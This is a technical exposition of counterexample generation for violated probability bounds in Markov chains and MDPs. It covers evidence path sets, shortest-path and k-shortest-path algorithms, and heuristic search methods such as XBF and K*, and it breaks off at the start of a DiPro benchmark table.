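# Counterexamples and Critical Subsystems for Violated Probabilistic Safety Bounds

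## Markov models and what it means to break a probability bound

Probabilistic model checking is a method for computing whether a system with random behaviour keeps its risks within stated limits. It grew out of ordinary model checking, in which an engineer writes a formal model of a system (its possible states and the steps between them) and a formal requirement, and a program called a model checker determines whether the model meets the requirement. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes three possible outcomes: the requirement holds, the model violates it, or the computer runs out of resources.

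Distributed protocols use coin tosses to break ties between identical machines, sensors return noisy readings, and physical components fail. Requirements for systems with this kind of randomness therefore set bounds on probabilities. For instance, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state may have to stay below 0.1. When a model violates such a bound, the engineer needs a counterexample, which proves the violation and gives some lead on its cause. Most branches of model checking had counterexamples from the beginning, but *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) reports that researchers in the probabilistic branch turned to them only some fifteen years after the first studies.

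### Why one trace refutes an ordinary safety property

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set. Informally, a safety property is a requirement that some "bad thing" never happens, such as two processes entering their critical sections at the same time. For the formal version, write σ for an execution and σᵢ for its first i states. Then P is a safety property if, for every execution σ,

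σ ∉ P implies that there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable step, and nothing that follows can undo it. Since the property has to hold on every run, a single bad run refutes it. If the violation happens after i steps, the run can be cut off there, leaving a finite trace from the initial state to the failure.

Model checkers routinely print such traces. According to the PRISM manual page *Non-probabilistic Properties*, if a user checks `A [ G "inv" ]` (the condition "inv" holds in every state of every run) and the result is "false", the model checker also gives a path to a state where the condition fails. The user can replay that path step by step and see which move was the mistake.

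### Markov chains and the probability of a path

A Markov chain moves from state to state in steps, each with a fixed probability that depends only on the current state. Formally, it consists of a set of states S, an initial state, a table P(s, s′) of the probability of moving from s to s′, and labels that mark states of interest, such as bad states. The probabilities of all moves out of a state add up to 1.

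The running example is a chain with five states. It models a vehicle on a short trip that may include an icy stretch or a ramp.

| From | Next state and probability |
|---|---|
| start | ice 0.5, ramp 0.3, done 0.2 |
| ice | ice 0.5, crash 0.2, done 0.3 |
| ramp | crash 0.5, done 0.5 |
| crash | crash 1 |
| done | done 1 |

The trip ends in the crash state or the done state, and the chain never leaves either one after reaching it. The vehicle may stay on the ice for several steps before the chain changes state.

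A finite path is a sequence of states in which every step has positive probability, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The path start, ramp, crash has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The path start, ice, crash has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and one extra step of waiting on the ice halves that to 0.05. Strictly speaking, each of these numbers is the probability of the set of all infinite runs that begin with the path. If one path were the beginning of another, their sets of runs would overlap, and adding their probabilities would count some runs twice. Stopping every path at its first arrival in a bad state prevents this, because then no path can be the beginning of another.

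### The probability of ever reaching a crash

Infinitely many paths of the example end in a crash, since the vehicle can wait on the ice for any number of steps. Nobody has to list them. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, give the standard equations, with one unknown p(s) for each state s and a set T of target states:

- p(s) = 1 if s is in T;
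- p(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to T;
- p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′), summed over all successors s′, in every other case.

For the example, with crash as the only target, they read:

```
p(crash) = 1
p(done)  = 0
p(ice)   = 0.5·p(ice) + 0.2·p(crash) + 0.3·p(done)
p(ramp)  = 0.5·p(crash) + 0.5·p(done)
p(start) = 0.5·p(ice) + 0.3·p(ramp) + 0.2·p(done)
```

The ice equation reduces to 0.5·p(ice) = 0.2, so p(ice) = 0.4. Since p(ramp) = 0.5, p(start) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. Adding up the path probabilities gives the same result. The single ramp path contributes 0.15, and the ice paths contribute 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, which converges to 0.20.

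The clause that sets p(s) to 0 is needed to make the solution unique. Without it, the equation for done would be p(done) = p(done), which any number satisfies. A backward search from the target finds the states to which the clause applies, in time linear in the size of the model.

For large models, most tools approximate the solution by value iteration, as Batz, Junges and colleagues note in *PrIC3* (2020). The method starts with 1 in the bad states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the right-hand sides of the equations. After i rounds, the value of a state is the probability of reaching a bad state within i steps. For the state start, the values are 0, 0.25, 0.30, 0.325, 0.3375 and so on, approaching 0.35. Hensel and colleagues warn that the stopping rule in most tools does not guarantee a result within the stated precision. Storm therefore also offers methods that bound the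 answer from both sides, as well as exact rational arithmetic. The imprecision mainly makes the verdict "holds" unreliable. Because the values approach the true probability from below, a value for start that exceeds the bound shows that the bound is violated, rounding errors aside.

### Writing "at most p"

The usual notation comes from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Han, Katoen and Damman, in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, build PCTL formulas from state labels, "not", "and", and an operator P, which puts a probability bound on a condition on paths. The basic condition is "until", written Φ U Ψ, which holds on a path that reaches a Ψ-state and passes only through Φ-states before it. The step-bounded form, Φ U≤h Ψ, also requires the path to reach the Ψ-state within h steps. "Eventually Ψ", written F Ψ or ◇Ψ, is the special case of "until" in which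 any states may come before the Ψ-state.

Suppose the vehicle's designers accept a crash probability of at most 0.18. In PCTL that requirement is

P≤0.18 (F crash).

The requirement holds in a state if the probability of eventually reaching a crash from that state is at most 0.18. It fails in start, where this probability is 0.35. In PRISM's input language, documented in *The P operator*, the requirement is written `P<=0.18 [ F "crash" ]`, and PRISM returns false for it. The query `P=? [ F "crash" ]` returns the probability itself. A requirement that sets an upper or lower limit on the probability of reaching a set of target states is called a reachability bound. Safety requirements are naturally expressed as upper bounds, and most of the theory starts from these.

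### Models with choices

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends a Markov chain with choices. Each state has one or more available actions, and the chosen action determines the probability of each possible next state. These choices can represent a controller's actions, an attacker's messages, or the unpredictable order in which a protocol's processes run.

Probabilities in an MDP are defined only once a scheduler, a rule for choosing actions, has been fixed. In general, a scheduler maps the whole path so far to a probability distribution over the actions available in the last state. A memoryless scheduler depends only on the current state, and a deterministic one always picks a single action. A scheduler is also called a strategy, an adversary or, especially for a learning agent, a policy. Applying a scheduler to an MDP yields an ordinary Markov chain, the induced chain, to which everything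 above applies.

In a small model from Ábrahám and colleagues, the probability of reaching state s₁ depends heavily on the scheduler. In state s₀, action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ with probability 0.6. In s₂, action a stays in s₂ forever, and action b leads to s₁ with probability 1. Starting from s₀, the probability of reaching s₁ is 0.4 if the scheduler picks a in both states, and 1 if it picks a in s₀ and b in s₂.

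An MDP satisfies an upper bound on a probability only if the bound holds under every scheduler, so the checker computes the maximum probability over all schedulers. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) points out that the maximum probability of reaching a goal equals the optimal value function in reinforcement learning when the reward is 1 on entering the goal and 0 otherwise, without discounting.

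### No single path breaks the bound of 0.18

The vehicle's most likely crash path is start, ramp, crash, with probability 0.15. Every other crash path crosses the ice and has probability at most 0.10. No single path exceeds the bound of 0.18, but the chain's total crash probability is well above it.

The ramp path alone is not a counterexample, because the same path can occur with the same probability in a chain that satisfies the requirement. If we change the chain so that the vehicle never crashes on the ice, but leave the ramp as it was, the total crash probability is 0.15, which is within the bound. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of single runs, so one run outside the set is enough to show a violation. A bound of 0.18, however, permits crashes if they are rare enough, so it constrains all the runs taken together.

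How much evidence a refutation needs depends on the bound. If the bound were 0.10, the ramp path alone would be enough. If it were 0, any crash path would be enough, however improbable, and Batz and colleagues note that the problem then reduces to whether the model can reach a bad state. For higher bounds, they write, the proof requires a set of paths, possibly with cycles, whose joint probability exceeds the bound. Realistic models usually require such a set because the probability of a long path is a product of many factors below 1, and even the most probable path often falls far below the bound, as Han and colleagues observe.

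In *Probably Safe or Live*, Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014) extended the distinction between safety and liveness (the requirement that something good eventually happens) to Markov chains. They proved that, for these models, safety properties still have only finite counterexamples and liveness properties have none.

### Why the number 0.35 does not locate the fault

The model checker has returned a probability of 0.35, which is above the limit of 0.18, so the chain violates the bound. The engineer now has to change something, but the probability alone doesn't show what. A chain that went straight from start to crash with probability 0.35 would produce the same output but need a completely different repair.

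Fixing the ice lowers the crash probability from start more than fixing the ramp, even though the solved equations give a higher crash probability from the ramp (0.5) than from the ice (0.4), and the likeliest crash path runs over the ramp. Making the ramp completely safe lowers the crash probability from start to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which still violates the bound. Making the ice safe instead lowers it to 0.15, which satisfies the bound. The ice matters more because half of all trips reach it, while only three in ten reach the ramp. If the ramp has to stay as it is, the crash probability from the ice must fall from 0.4 to 0.06 or less to satisfy the bound.

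With five states, a reader can work this out by hand. Tools such as PRISM handle models with millions of states, where the same output is one number for the initial state and, on request, one for every other state. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, describe explaining a verdict as a separate challenge from reaching it, and note that probabilistic models have no canonical form of explanation.

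### The forms that evidence can take

Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence that a bound is violated. A path set is a collection of failure paths whose probabilities add up to more than the bound. A critical subsystem is a part of the model that breaks the bound by itself. For an MDP, either of these must come with a scheduler that resolves the nondeterministic choices. A Farkas certificate is a vector of numbers that proves the verdict by satisfying a system of linear inequalities, so a third party can check it without trusting the model checker. A critical command set is a selection of commands from the model's source text that suffice to cause the violation. Dedicated algorithms compute this evidence after the model checker has established that the bound fails. When Ábrahám and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no method that produced a probabilistic counterexample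 during the check itself. *PrIC3* has since introduced one, an algorithm that searches for a proof of the bound and, if none exists, ends with a subsystem that violates it.

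## Counterexamples as sets of finite paths

A set of paths is the form of counterexample closest to an ordinary model checker's output, because each path is a finite trace to a bad state. Han and colleagues defined these sets and showed that standard shortest-path algorithms can find them. Ábrahám and colleagues point out that such a set can also be drawn as a finite tree, with the initial state at the root and a bad state at every leaf.

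### Evidences and the sets they form

An evidence is a finite path from the initial state that satisfies the condition inside the probability operator and has no shorter prefix that satisfies it. For the condition "eventually crash", the path must end when it first reaches the crash state. In the vehicle example, the path start, ramp, crash is an evidence. If it is extended by another step in the crash state, it is no longer an evidence, because the first three states already satisfy the condition.

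The vehicle has infinitely many evidences. In descending order of probability, the list begins like this:

| Evidence | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| start, ramp, crash | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| start, ice, crash | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| start, ice, ice, crash | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| start, ice (3 times), crash | 0.025 | 0.325 |
| start, ice (4 times), crash | 0.0125 | 0.3375 |
| start, ice (5 times), crash | 0.00625 | 0.34375 |

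For a bound "at most p", with p strictly between 0 and 1, Han and colleagues define:

- a strongest evidence: an evidence of highest probability;
- a counterexample: a set of evidences whose probabilities add up to more than p;
- a minimal counterexample: a counterexample such that no other has fewer paths;
- a smallest counterexample: a minimal counterexample whose total probability is the highest among all minimal ones.

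For the earlier bound of 0.18, one path is not enough, since the strongest evidence has probability 0.15. The ramp path and the shortest ice path have a total probability of 0.25, which exceeds the bound. The ramp path and the second ice path total 0.20, so that pair is also a minimal counterexample, but not a smallest one. No other pair exceeds 0.18.

A "minimal" counterexample here is one with the fewest possible paths, which is a stronger requirement than having no superfluous path. For example, the four likeliest ice paths have a total probability of 0.1875. Removing any one of them lowers the total to 0.175 or less, which no longer exceeds the bound, so none is superfluous. But this set has twice as many paths as the smallest counterexample, which contains one path from each hazard. An engineer might still prefer the larger set because it proves that the ice alone breaks the bound, and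 hence that no repair of the ramp can be enough. The smallest counterexample does not show this. Han and colleagues prefer the smallest one because a short list is easier to study and a large excess over the bound makes the violation more obvious. Those are reasonable grounds, but neither concerns finding the cause.

A minimal counterexample need not contain the strongest evidence. If the bound were 0.08, the shortest ice path and the ramp path would each exceed it, so either would be a minimal counterexample by itself. A smallest counterexample, however, always contains a strongest evidence. If it didn't, replacing any of its paths with one would raise the total probability without changing the number of paths.

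Checking a path set does not require solving equations. The checker confirms that the paths are distinct and that each follows transitions of the chain and stops at its first bad state. It then multiplies the transition probabilities along each path and adds the products.

### Why finitely many paths are enough for "at most p"

The definition of a counterexample allows infinite sets, which can't be listed in full. But whenever a chain violates an "at most" bound, some finite set of evidences is enough to prove the violation.

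Suppose the probabilities of all evidences add up to q, and q is greater than p. A finite chain has only countably many finite paths, so the evidences can stand in a list σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on. (If the list ends, there is nothing to prove.) Let aⱼ be the total probability of the first j of them. All the terms are positive, so the order of the list makes no difference to the limit, and the totals aⱼ converge to q. Convergence means that the totals eventually come within any given positive distance of q. The number q − p is a positive distance. So there is some N for which

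q − a_N < q − p,

and therefore a_N > p. The first N evidences form a finite counterexample.

The argument does not establish how large N is. In the vehicle example, N is easy to calculate because the ramp path and the n shortest ice paths have a total probability of 0.35 − 0.2/2ⁿ. A bound of 0.34 requires six paths, 0.349 requires nine, and 0.349999 requires nineteen. Halving the distance between the bound and the true probability adds about one path.

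### The exception for "less than p"

If the requirement is instead "the crash probability is less than 0.35", the vehicle violates it, because its crash probability is exactly 0.35. A counterexample must then be a set of evidences with a total probability of at least 0.35. Every evidence has positive probability, so leaving out any one brings the total below 0.35. The only counterexample is therefore the complete set, which is infinite. Han and colleagues use the same kind of example, a state with a self-loop, to show that their finiteness result does not hold for strict bounds.

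The exception arises only if the true probability equals the bound and the chain has infinitely many evidences. The first three paths in the table have a total probability of exactly 0.30, which is enough to refute the requirement "less than 0.30", but refuting "at most 0.30" takes a fourth path.

Value iteration has the same problem. After i rounds, its value for the start state includes only the probability of evidences with at most i steps, and there are finitely many of those. In exact arithmetic, the value therefore stays below 0.35 after any number of rounds and never refutes the bound "less than 0.35".

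### The likeliest path is a shortest path

Finding a strongest evidence means choosing, from infinitely many paths, one with the largest product of probabilities. Han and colleagues reduce this to the shortest-path problem on a graph, for which fast algorithms have existed since the 1950s.

They first adapt the chain to the formula Φ U Ψ ("Φ until Ψ"). A path that enters a state satisfying neither Φ nor Ψ before reaching a state that satisfies Ψ can no longer satisfy the formula, so they turn such states into dead ends. They also replace the outgoing transitions of every state that satisfies Ψ with a single transition to a new state t. All evidences now lead to t, and their probabilities stay the same because the added transition has probability 1.

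Then they replace each transition probability by a weight:

w(s, s′) = −log P(s, s′).

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the weights along a path σ add up to −log P(σ), where P(σ) is the probability of the path. More probable paths therefore have lower total weight, and the most probable path to t is the one with the least weight. The weights are nonnegative because probabilities are at most 1. The two steps together take time linear in the size of the chain.

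With natural logarithms, the vehicle's weights are 0.693 for a probability of 0.5, 1.204 for 0.3 and 1.609 for 0.2. The example has a single crash state, which can serve as the target itself. Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a provisional distance from the start for every state it has seen, and it repeatedly finalizes the state with the lowest one. On the vehicle it goes as follows:

1. It finalizes start at distance 0. This gives ice 0.693, ramp 1.204 and done 1.609.
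2. It finalizes ice. The crash state gets the provisional distance 0.693 + 1.609 = 2.303 (with unrounded weights).
3. It finalizes ramp. The route over the ramp has length 1.204 + 0.693 = 1.897, so the crash distance drops to 1.897.
4. It finalizes done, which leads nowhere, and then crash at 1.897.

Converting back gives e^(−1.897) = 0.15, the probability of the ramp path. Finalizing states early is safe only because weights are never negative, so a longer detour can't have a lower total weight.

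For a chain with n states and m transitions, Dijkstra's algorithm takes O(m + n log n) time with suitable data structures. It is also fast in practice. In his 2008 master's thesis, *Representing PCTL Counterexamples*, Damman timed several Python implementations on artificial graphs, and the slowest took about six seconds for 50,000 nodes.

### Likeliest paths under a step limit

Some requirements limit the number of steps, for instance "a crash within 3 steps has probability at most 0.18". Dijkstra's algorithm can then return a path with more steps than the limit h allows, because it finds the most probable path of any length. This can't happen if h is at least n − 1, where n is the number of states, because the algorithm's path never visits a state twice.

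Damman uses a graph of four nodes to show that an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can return a path that exceeds a step limit. The route from s to s₁ has weight 3 if taken directly and total weight 2 through s₂. From s₁, one more step reaches the target t. Under a limit of two steps, only the direct route to s₁ leaves a step for reaching t. But the algorithm stores only the best predecessor of each node, so it records s₂ as the predecessor of s₁, and tracing the route back from t gives a path of three steps.

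The remedy is to keep a separate record for each number of steps. Let d_i(v) be the least weight of a path from the initial state s to v with exactly i steps. Then d₀(s) = 0, d₀(v) is infinite for every other state, and

d_i(v) = min over all transitions (u, v) of [ d_{i−1}(u) + w(u, v) ].

This is the Bellman-Ford algorithm with the step count made explicit. The answer is the smallest of d₀(t), …, d_h(t). If the model contains the added state t, the limit increases by one to allow for the extra step. Each of the h rounds processes every transition once, so the running time is O(hm). Han and colleagues mention the Viterbi algorithm as an alternative with the same running time. It maximizes products of probabilities directly, without logarithms.

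Damman gets the same result another way. He makes h + 1 copies of the graph and redirects every edge so that it leads from one copy to the next. A path can therefore follow at most h of these edges. Every copy of t is connected at weight 0 to a final target, so paths of all permitted lengths can end there. Any unmodified shortest-path algorithm works on the enlarged graph. The step limit adds little to the running time because the new graph has no cycles, even if the old one had many, and finding shortest paths in graphs without cycles takes only linear time. The Bellman-Ford version explores the same copies but creates them as it needs them.

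### The k likeliest paths form a smallest counterexample

One path is rarely enough, so the search must continue to the second most likely path, the third, and so on. Adding paths in this order until their total probability exceeds p produces a smallest counterexample.

Such an order exists even with infinitely many evidences. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so for any ε > 0, only finitely many of them (at most 1/ε) have probability ε or more. Let k be the smallest number such that the k most probable evidences have total probability above p.

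In any set of j evidences ranked by probability, the i-th member is at most as probable as the i-th likeliest evidence overall. The set's total probability is therefore at most that of the j likeliest evidences. If j is less than k, the j likeliest have a total of at most p, so no set of j evidences is a counterexample. The k likeliest evidences are therefore a minimal counterexample. They are also a smallest counterexample, because no other set of k evidences has a higher total.

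There can be several smallest counterexamples when evidences have equal probability. In an example from Han and colleagues, the five most probable evidences shown have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. With a bound of 0.5, the top three are enough because their probabilities sum to 0.55. With a bound of 0.19, either of the top two is enough on its own.

### Finding the next path without starting over

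This is known as the k shortest paths problem. Many algorithms for it need k in advance, but here k is unknown until the paths' total probability exceeds p, so the algorithm has to produce paths one at a time until that happens. Han and colleagues consider two algorithms that can do this, one by David Eppstein and the recursive enumeration algorithm of Víctor Jiménez and Andrés Marzal.

Recursive enumeration uses the fact that if one of the best paths to a state v arrives through a predecessor u, then the part of it that ends in u is one of the best paths to u. So for each state v, the algorithm keeps a short list of candidates, with at most one for each predecessor, and picks the best candidate as the next path to v. If that candidate extended, say, the third-best path to u, the algorithm replaces it with the extension of the fourth-best path to u, calling itself to compute that path if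 necessary.

In the vehicle example, the crash state has two predecessors, ramp and ice. The candidates are the best path to the ramp followed by a crash, with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the best path to the ice followed by a crash, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The algorithm takes the ramp path first. No second path leads to the ramp, so this candidate has no successor. The total of 0.15 is below the bound of 0.18, so the algorithm takes the ice path next. This raises the total to 0.25, which exceeds the bound, and the search stops.

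If the bound had been 0.28, the algorithm would have had to compute the second-best path to the ice state. The ice state is a predecessor of itself, so one candidate is the best path to it extended by one step of waiting, which has probability 0.25. Adding a crash to this path gives a probability of 0.05, the third entry in the table. Repeating this produces all the other ice paths without any special treatment of the loop.

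While it runs, the algorithm stores each path only as a weight and a pointer to the shorter path it extends. It reconstructs the full sequence of states by following the pointers back.

The running times, where k is the number of paths in the result and h the step limit, are:

| Task | Algorithm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest evidence | Dijkstra | O(m + n log n) |
| Strongest evidence, at most h steps | Bellman-Ford by step count | O(hm) |
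| Smallest counterexample | Eppstein | O(m + n log n + k) |
| Smallest counterexample | recursive enumeration | O(m + kn log(m/n)) |
| Smallest counterexample, at most h steps | adapted recursive enumeration | O(hm + hk log(m/n)) |

Han and colleagues knew of no existing algorithm for the task in the last row, so they adapted recursive enumeration by adding the step count to its records. Eppstein's algorithm has the best theoretical running time for the task without a step limit. Damman reports that recursive enumeration is usually faster in practice, because Eppstein's method begins with a slow preparatory phase that saves time only after a very large number of paths. Another algorithm, K*, appeared after Damman had finished his experiments. It can work with only part of the graph in memory, which matters for heuristic search in very large models.

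### What "pseudo-polynomial" hides

All the running times for smallest counterexamples contain k, so Han and colleagues call them pseudo-polynomial. An algorithm is pseudo-polynomial if its running time is polynomial in the value of some number, whereas an ordinary polynomial algorithm's running time is polynomial in the length of the input. In the textbook k shortest paths problem, k is part of the input. Writing k = 1,000,000 takes seven digits, but producing a million paths takes at least a million steps.

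For counterexamples, however, k is not part of the input. It follows from the chain and the bound, and it can be exponential in the number of states. For example, suppose a system passes through twenty forks in a row. At each fork it goes left or right, each with probability 0.5, and the two branches rejoin before the next fork. After the last fork it always fails. This chain has 61 states and no loops except the one at the final state. It has 2²⁰ evidences, all equally probable, so a counterexample to a bound of 0.5 needs more than half of them, or at least 524,289 paths. Another fork adds three states and roughly doubles that number.

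A model checker gets the failure probability of this chain by solving 61 simple equations. The proof consists of half a million paths, and a faster shortest-path algorithm wouldn't help, because the time is spent writing out the paths. The practical value of path sets depends on how large k is in the models people want to check.

### A loop that fails once in a hundred rounds

Consider a machine that works in rounds and fails in each round with probability 0.01. It fails eventually with probability 1, so it breaks every bound below 1. There is one evidence for each possible round of failure. The evidence for round i has probability 0.99^(i−1) × 0.01, and the first k together have

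1 − 0.99^k.

This number first exceeds 0.5 at k = 69, 0.999 at k = 688 and 0.9999 at k = 917. Han and colleagues use a loop of this kind to show how large a smallest counterexample can get, and they report 689 paths for a bound of 0.9999. The correct count is 917, a third higher, which makes their point somewhat stronger. Their figure matches a bound of 0.999 with k − 1 in the exponent, as they write it, but the exponent should be k for the number of paths they list.

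The number of paths also grows as failures get rarer. With a failure probability of 0.001 per round, a counterexample to a bound of 0.5 needs 693 paths instead of 69. This is a problem because probabilistic model checking is mostly for systems that fail rarely.

The first of the 917 paths shows the failure. The second shows the same failure after one round without it, and the last shows it after 916 such rounds. Han and colleagues remark that the sheer number of evidences reduces the significance of each. In this example, the strongest evidence has only 1 percent of the total probability, yet it contains all the information about the fault except that the machine repeats the round.

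### Counting the paths of a leader election

The loop is artificial, so Han and colleagues examined whether the same thing happens in a real protocol, synchronous leader election. In this protocol, N identical processes in a ring choose a leader from among themselves. Each process picks an identity at random from 1 to K, and the processes pass the identities around the ring until every process has seen all of them. If at least one identity is unique, the process with the highest unique identity becomes the leader. Otherwise, all processes pick again in a new round.

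The tested property is "the probability of ever electing a leader is at most p". Electing a leader is the purpose of the protocol, so this is not a safety requirement. But it is a convenient test because the protocol elects a leader with probability 1 and so violates every bound below 1.

The number of evidences follows from a short calculation. In each round there are K^N equally likely ways to assign identities. Let W be the number of assignments in which no identity is unique, so that the round fails. After the random choice everything in the round is deterministic, and each assignment corresponds to exactly one way through the round. An evidence that ends in round R passes through R − 1 failed assignments and then one successful assignment. The number of such evidences is therefore

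W^(R−1) × (K^N − W),

and each of them has probability 1/K^(NR).

For four processes and two identities there are 2⁴ = 16 assignments. A round fails if all four processes pick the same identity, which can happen in 2 ways, or if they split two against two, which can happen in 6. So W = 8, and the other 8 assignments, with a split of three against one, produce a leader. Round R then has 8^(R−1) × 8 = 8^R evidences, each with probability 1/16^R:

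| Round | Evidences ending in it | Probability of each | Total after this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.0039 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.00024 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.000015 | 0.9375 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 0.00000095 | 0.96875 |

Each round adds half as much probability as the one before but needs eight times as many paths. A counterexample to a bound of 0.9 needs 2,223 paths, and one to a bound of 0.99 needs about 1.8 million.

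For larger rings, W comes from counting the ways to divide N processes into j groups of at least two members each. If S(N, j) is that number, then

W = Σ S(N, j) · K!/(K − j)!,

summed over all j up to K or N/2, whichever is lower. The factor K!/(K − j)! counts the ways to give the j groups different identities. For N = 4 and K = 2 this is 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 8, in agreement with the count by hand.

With six processes and two identities, W is 52 out of 64. Damman reports that this model has 329 states and 392 transitions, which is tiny for model checking, but its fifth round alone contains 87.7 million evidences. By the formula, refuting a bound of 0.5 requires about 640,000 paths, and refuting a bound of 0.6 requires about 40 million.

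Han and colleagues describe this growth as double exponential. That seems too strong, although the growth is still fast enough to make storing the paths difficult. W is less than K^N, so the number of evidences in round R is less than K^(NR). This bound is exponential in the product of N and R, whereas double exponential growth normally means that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

More identities make ties rarer, but they also increase the number of paths a counterexample needs. With four processes and twelve identities, the first round succeeds with probability 0.98, and its 20,328 successful assignments are all equally likely. A smallest counterexample to a bound of 0.5 consists of any 10,369 of them. The definition gives no basis for choosing among these sets, and no path in the chosen set is more informative than a successful path outside it.

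Damman's tables also show why enumeration is an unreliable way to find out whether a bound holds. For ten processes and two identities, the first five rounds comprise more than 20 trillion paths with a total probability of 0.094. Someone watching the total grow could easily conclude that it will level off near 0.1, but it converges to 1. If a bound does hold, a search through infinitely many evidences never ends, which is a good reason to run the model checker first.

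Han and colleagues see two problems with these numbers. The paths may not fit into memory and, more importantly in their view, no user could make sense of them. They propose describing many paths at once by a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns with repetition. The set of paths then no longer has to be finite, but Damman argues that infinitely many paths with a simple pattern can be easier to understand than a long finite list. For the machine that fails once in a hundred rounds, the pattern "any number of good rounds, then a failure" covers all the evidences, including the 917.

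## Finding likely failure paths in very large models

Dijkstra's algorithm and recursive enumeration, as described so far, need the complete graph, so a program must first generate and store every state of the model. For many models this is impossible. A common test case is Crowds, a protocol that hides the sender of a message by passing it around within a group. With 10 members and 20 sessions, the model has about 4.2 billion states. Jansen, Wimmer and colleagues report in *Symbolic Counterexample Generation for Large Discrete-Time Markov Chains* that the list of states for a still larger version did not fit on a hard disk.

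The source text of such a model is short, however, and a program can use it to compute any state's successors on demand. A search that works this way generates only the states it visits. In 2005, Aljazzar, Hermanns and Leue proposed using this kind of heuristic search to find high-probability failure runs.

### Expanding the most promising state first

The search keeps an open list of states that it has discovered but not yet expanded, and a closed list of expanded states. It gives each discovered state s a score

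f(s) = g(s) · h(s).

Here g(s) is the probability of the likeliest path found so far from the initial state to s, and h(s) is an estimate of the probability of the likeliest path from s to a bad state. Each round has three steps:

1. Take the open state s with the highest score, generate its successors and move s to the closed list.
2. Give each new successor s′ the value g(s′) = g(s) · P(s, s′) and put it on the open list.
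3. If a successor is already known, keep the higher of its old and new values. If the value of a closed state rises, reopen the state so that its successors benefit too.

With h = 1 everywhere, this is Dijkstra's algorithm on a graph that grows during the search. A better estimate requires knowledge of the model. For example, if a failure requires at least two more lost messages and each loss has probability 0.1, h(s) = 0.01 is a reasonable choice.

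The estimate is safe if it never underestimates the remaining probability or, in terms of the logarithmic weights, never overestimates the remaining distance. Suppose the search takes a bad state with score 0.15 from the open list. Any path it has not yet found must pass through some open state, whose score is at least the probability of the best path through it. No open state scores above 0.15, so no undiscovered path is more likely than the one just found.

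This argument fails if h underestimates the probability of reaching a crash. In the vehicle example, the most likely continuation to a crash has probability 0.2 from the ice and 0.5 from the ramp. If h is 0.2 for both, the ice scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the ramp scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The search expands the ice, reaches the crash with score 0.10, and reports the ice path as the most likely, although the ramp path has probability 0.15. The ice path does lead to a crash, but the search ranks it too high.

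### Stopping with most of the model unexplored

Suppose we stop the search at an arbitrary point and treat every transition into unexplored states as safe. Each crash path in the explored fragment is also a crash path of the full model, with the same probability. The full model may have other crash paths too, so the fragment's crash probability is a lower bound on the true one. The search can end as soon as this bound exceeds p. This holds for any fragment, whether or not the estimate guiding the search is safe.

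The extended best-first search (XBF) in Aljazzar and Leue's *Directed explicit state-space search in the generation of counterexamples* (2010) directly uses this bound. Ordinary best-first search stores only the best way into each state, but XBF, as Ábrahám and colleagues describe it, stores every transition it has used and collects a subgraph instead of separate paths. Whenever it reaches a bad state or a state already in the subgraph, it adds the whole explored part of the model from which that state is reachable. A model checker then computes the subgraph's failure probability.

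With the bound of 0.18 and h = 1, XBF needs two expansions for the vehicle. It expands start, then ice, which has the highest score (0.5). This reveals the crash state and the loop on the ice. The subgraph consists of start, ice and crash, and because it includes the loop, its crash probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. This exceeds the bound, so the search stops without expanding the ramp. Unlike the smallest path set, this subgraph proves that the ice alone is enough to break the bound.

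Treating the unexplored part as certain to fail gives an upper bound in the same way. If the search has also expanded the done state and found no way out of it, only the ramp remains unexplored, and the crash probability is at most 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. These bounds refute every limit below 0.20 and confirm every limit of 0.50 or more.

### K*: enumerating paths while the graph grows

Some uses call for a ranked list of paths. In *K∗*, Aljazzar and Leue introduced K*, a heuristic-guided algorithm that produces such a list without building the whole graph. It combines A*, which is best-first search guided by a safe estimate, and Eppstein's way of describing paths as detours.

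A* provides one best path to every state it has explored. Any other path differs from these by using certain extra transitions, and each of them reduces the probability by a fixed factor. For a transition from u to v, the factor is

g(u) · P(u, v) / g(v).

In the vehicle example, the best path to the crash has probability 0.15 and crosses the ramp. The transition from ice to crash is a detour with factor 0.10 / 0.15 = 2/3, and waiting on the ice is a detour with factor 0.5. A path that uses both has probability 0.15 × 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is the third entry in the earlier list of evidences. K* can therefore rank paths by multiplying a few factors, without searching the model again for each path.

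Before K* outputs a path, it must rule out a likelier one in the unexplored part of the model. It compares the path's probability with the highest score on the open list and resumes the A* search if an open state might still lead to a likelier path. K* thus lists paths, including those with loops, in order of length, as Aljazzar and Leue (2011) require.

### How much DiPro gained by not building the model

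The tool DiPro applies directed search to discrete- and continuous-time Markov chains, according to the University of Konstanz's *What is DiPro?*. It offers XBF, K* and Eppstein's algorithm. Jansen and colleagues ran all three with a limit of two hours and 30 GB of memory. Besides Crowds, they used a contract-signing protocol and the leader election protocol from the previous section.

| Model | States | Bound | True probability | XBF | Eppstein | K* |
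|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
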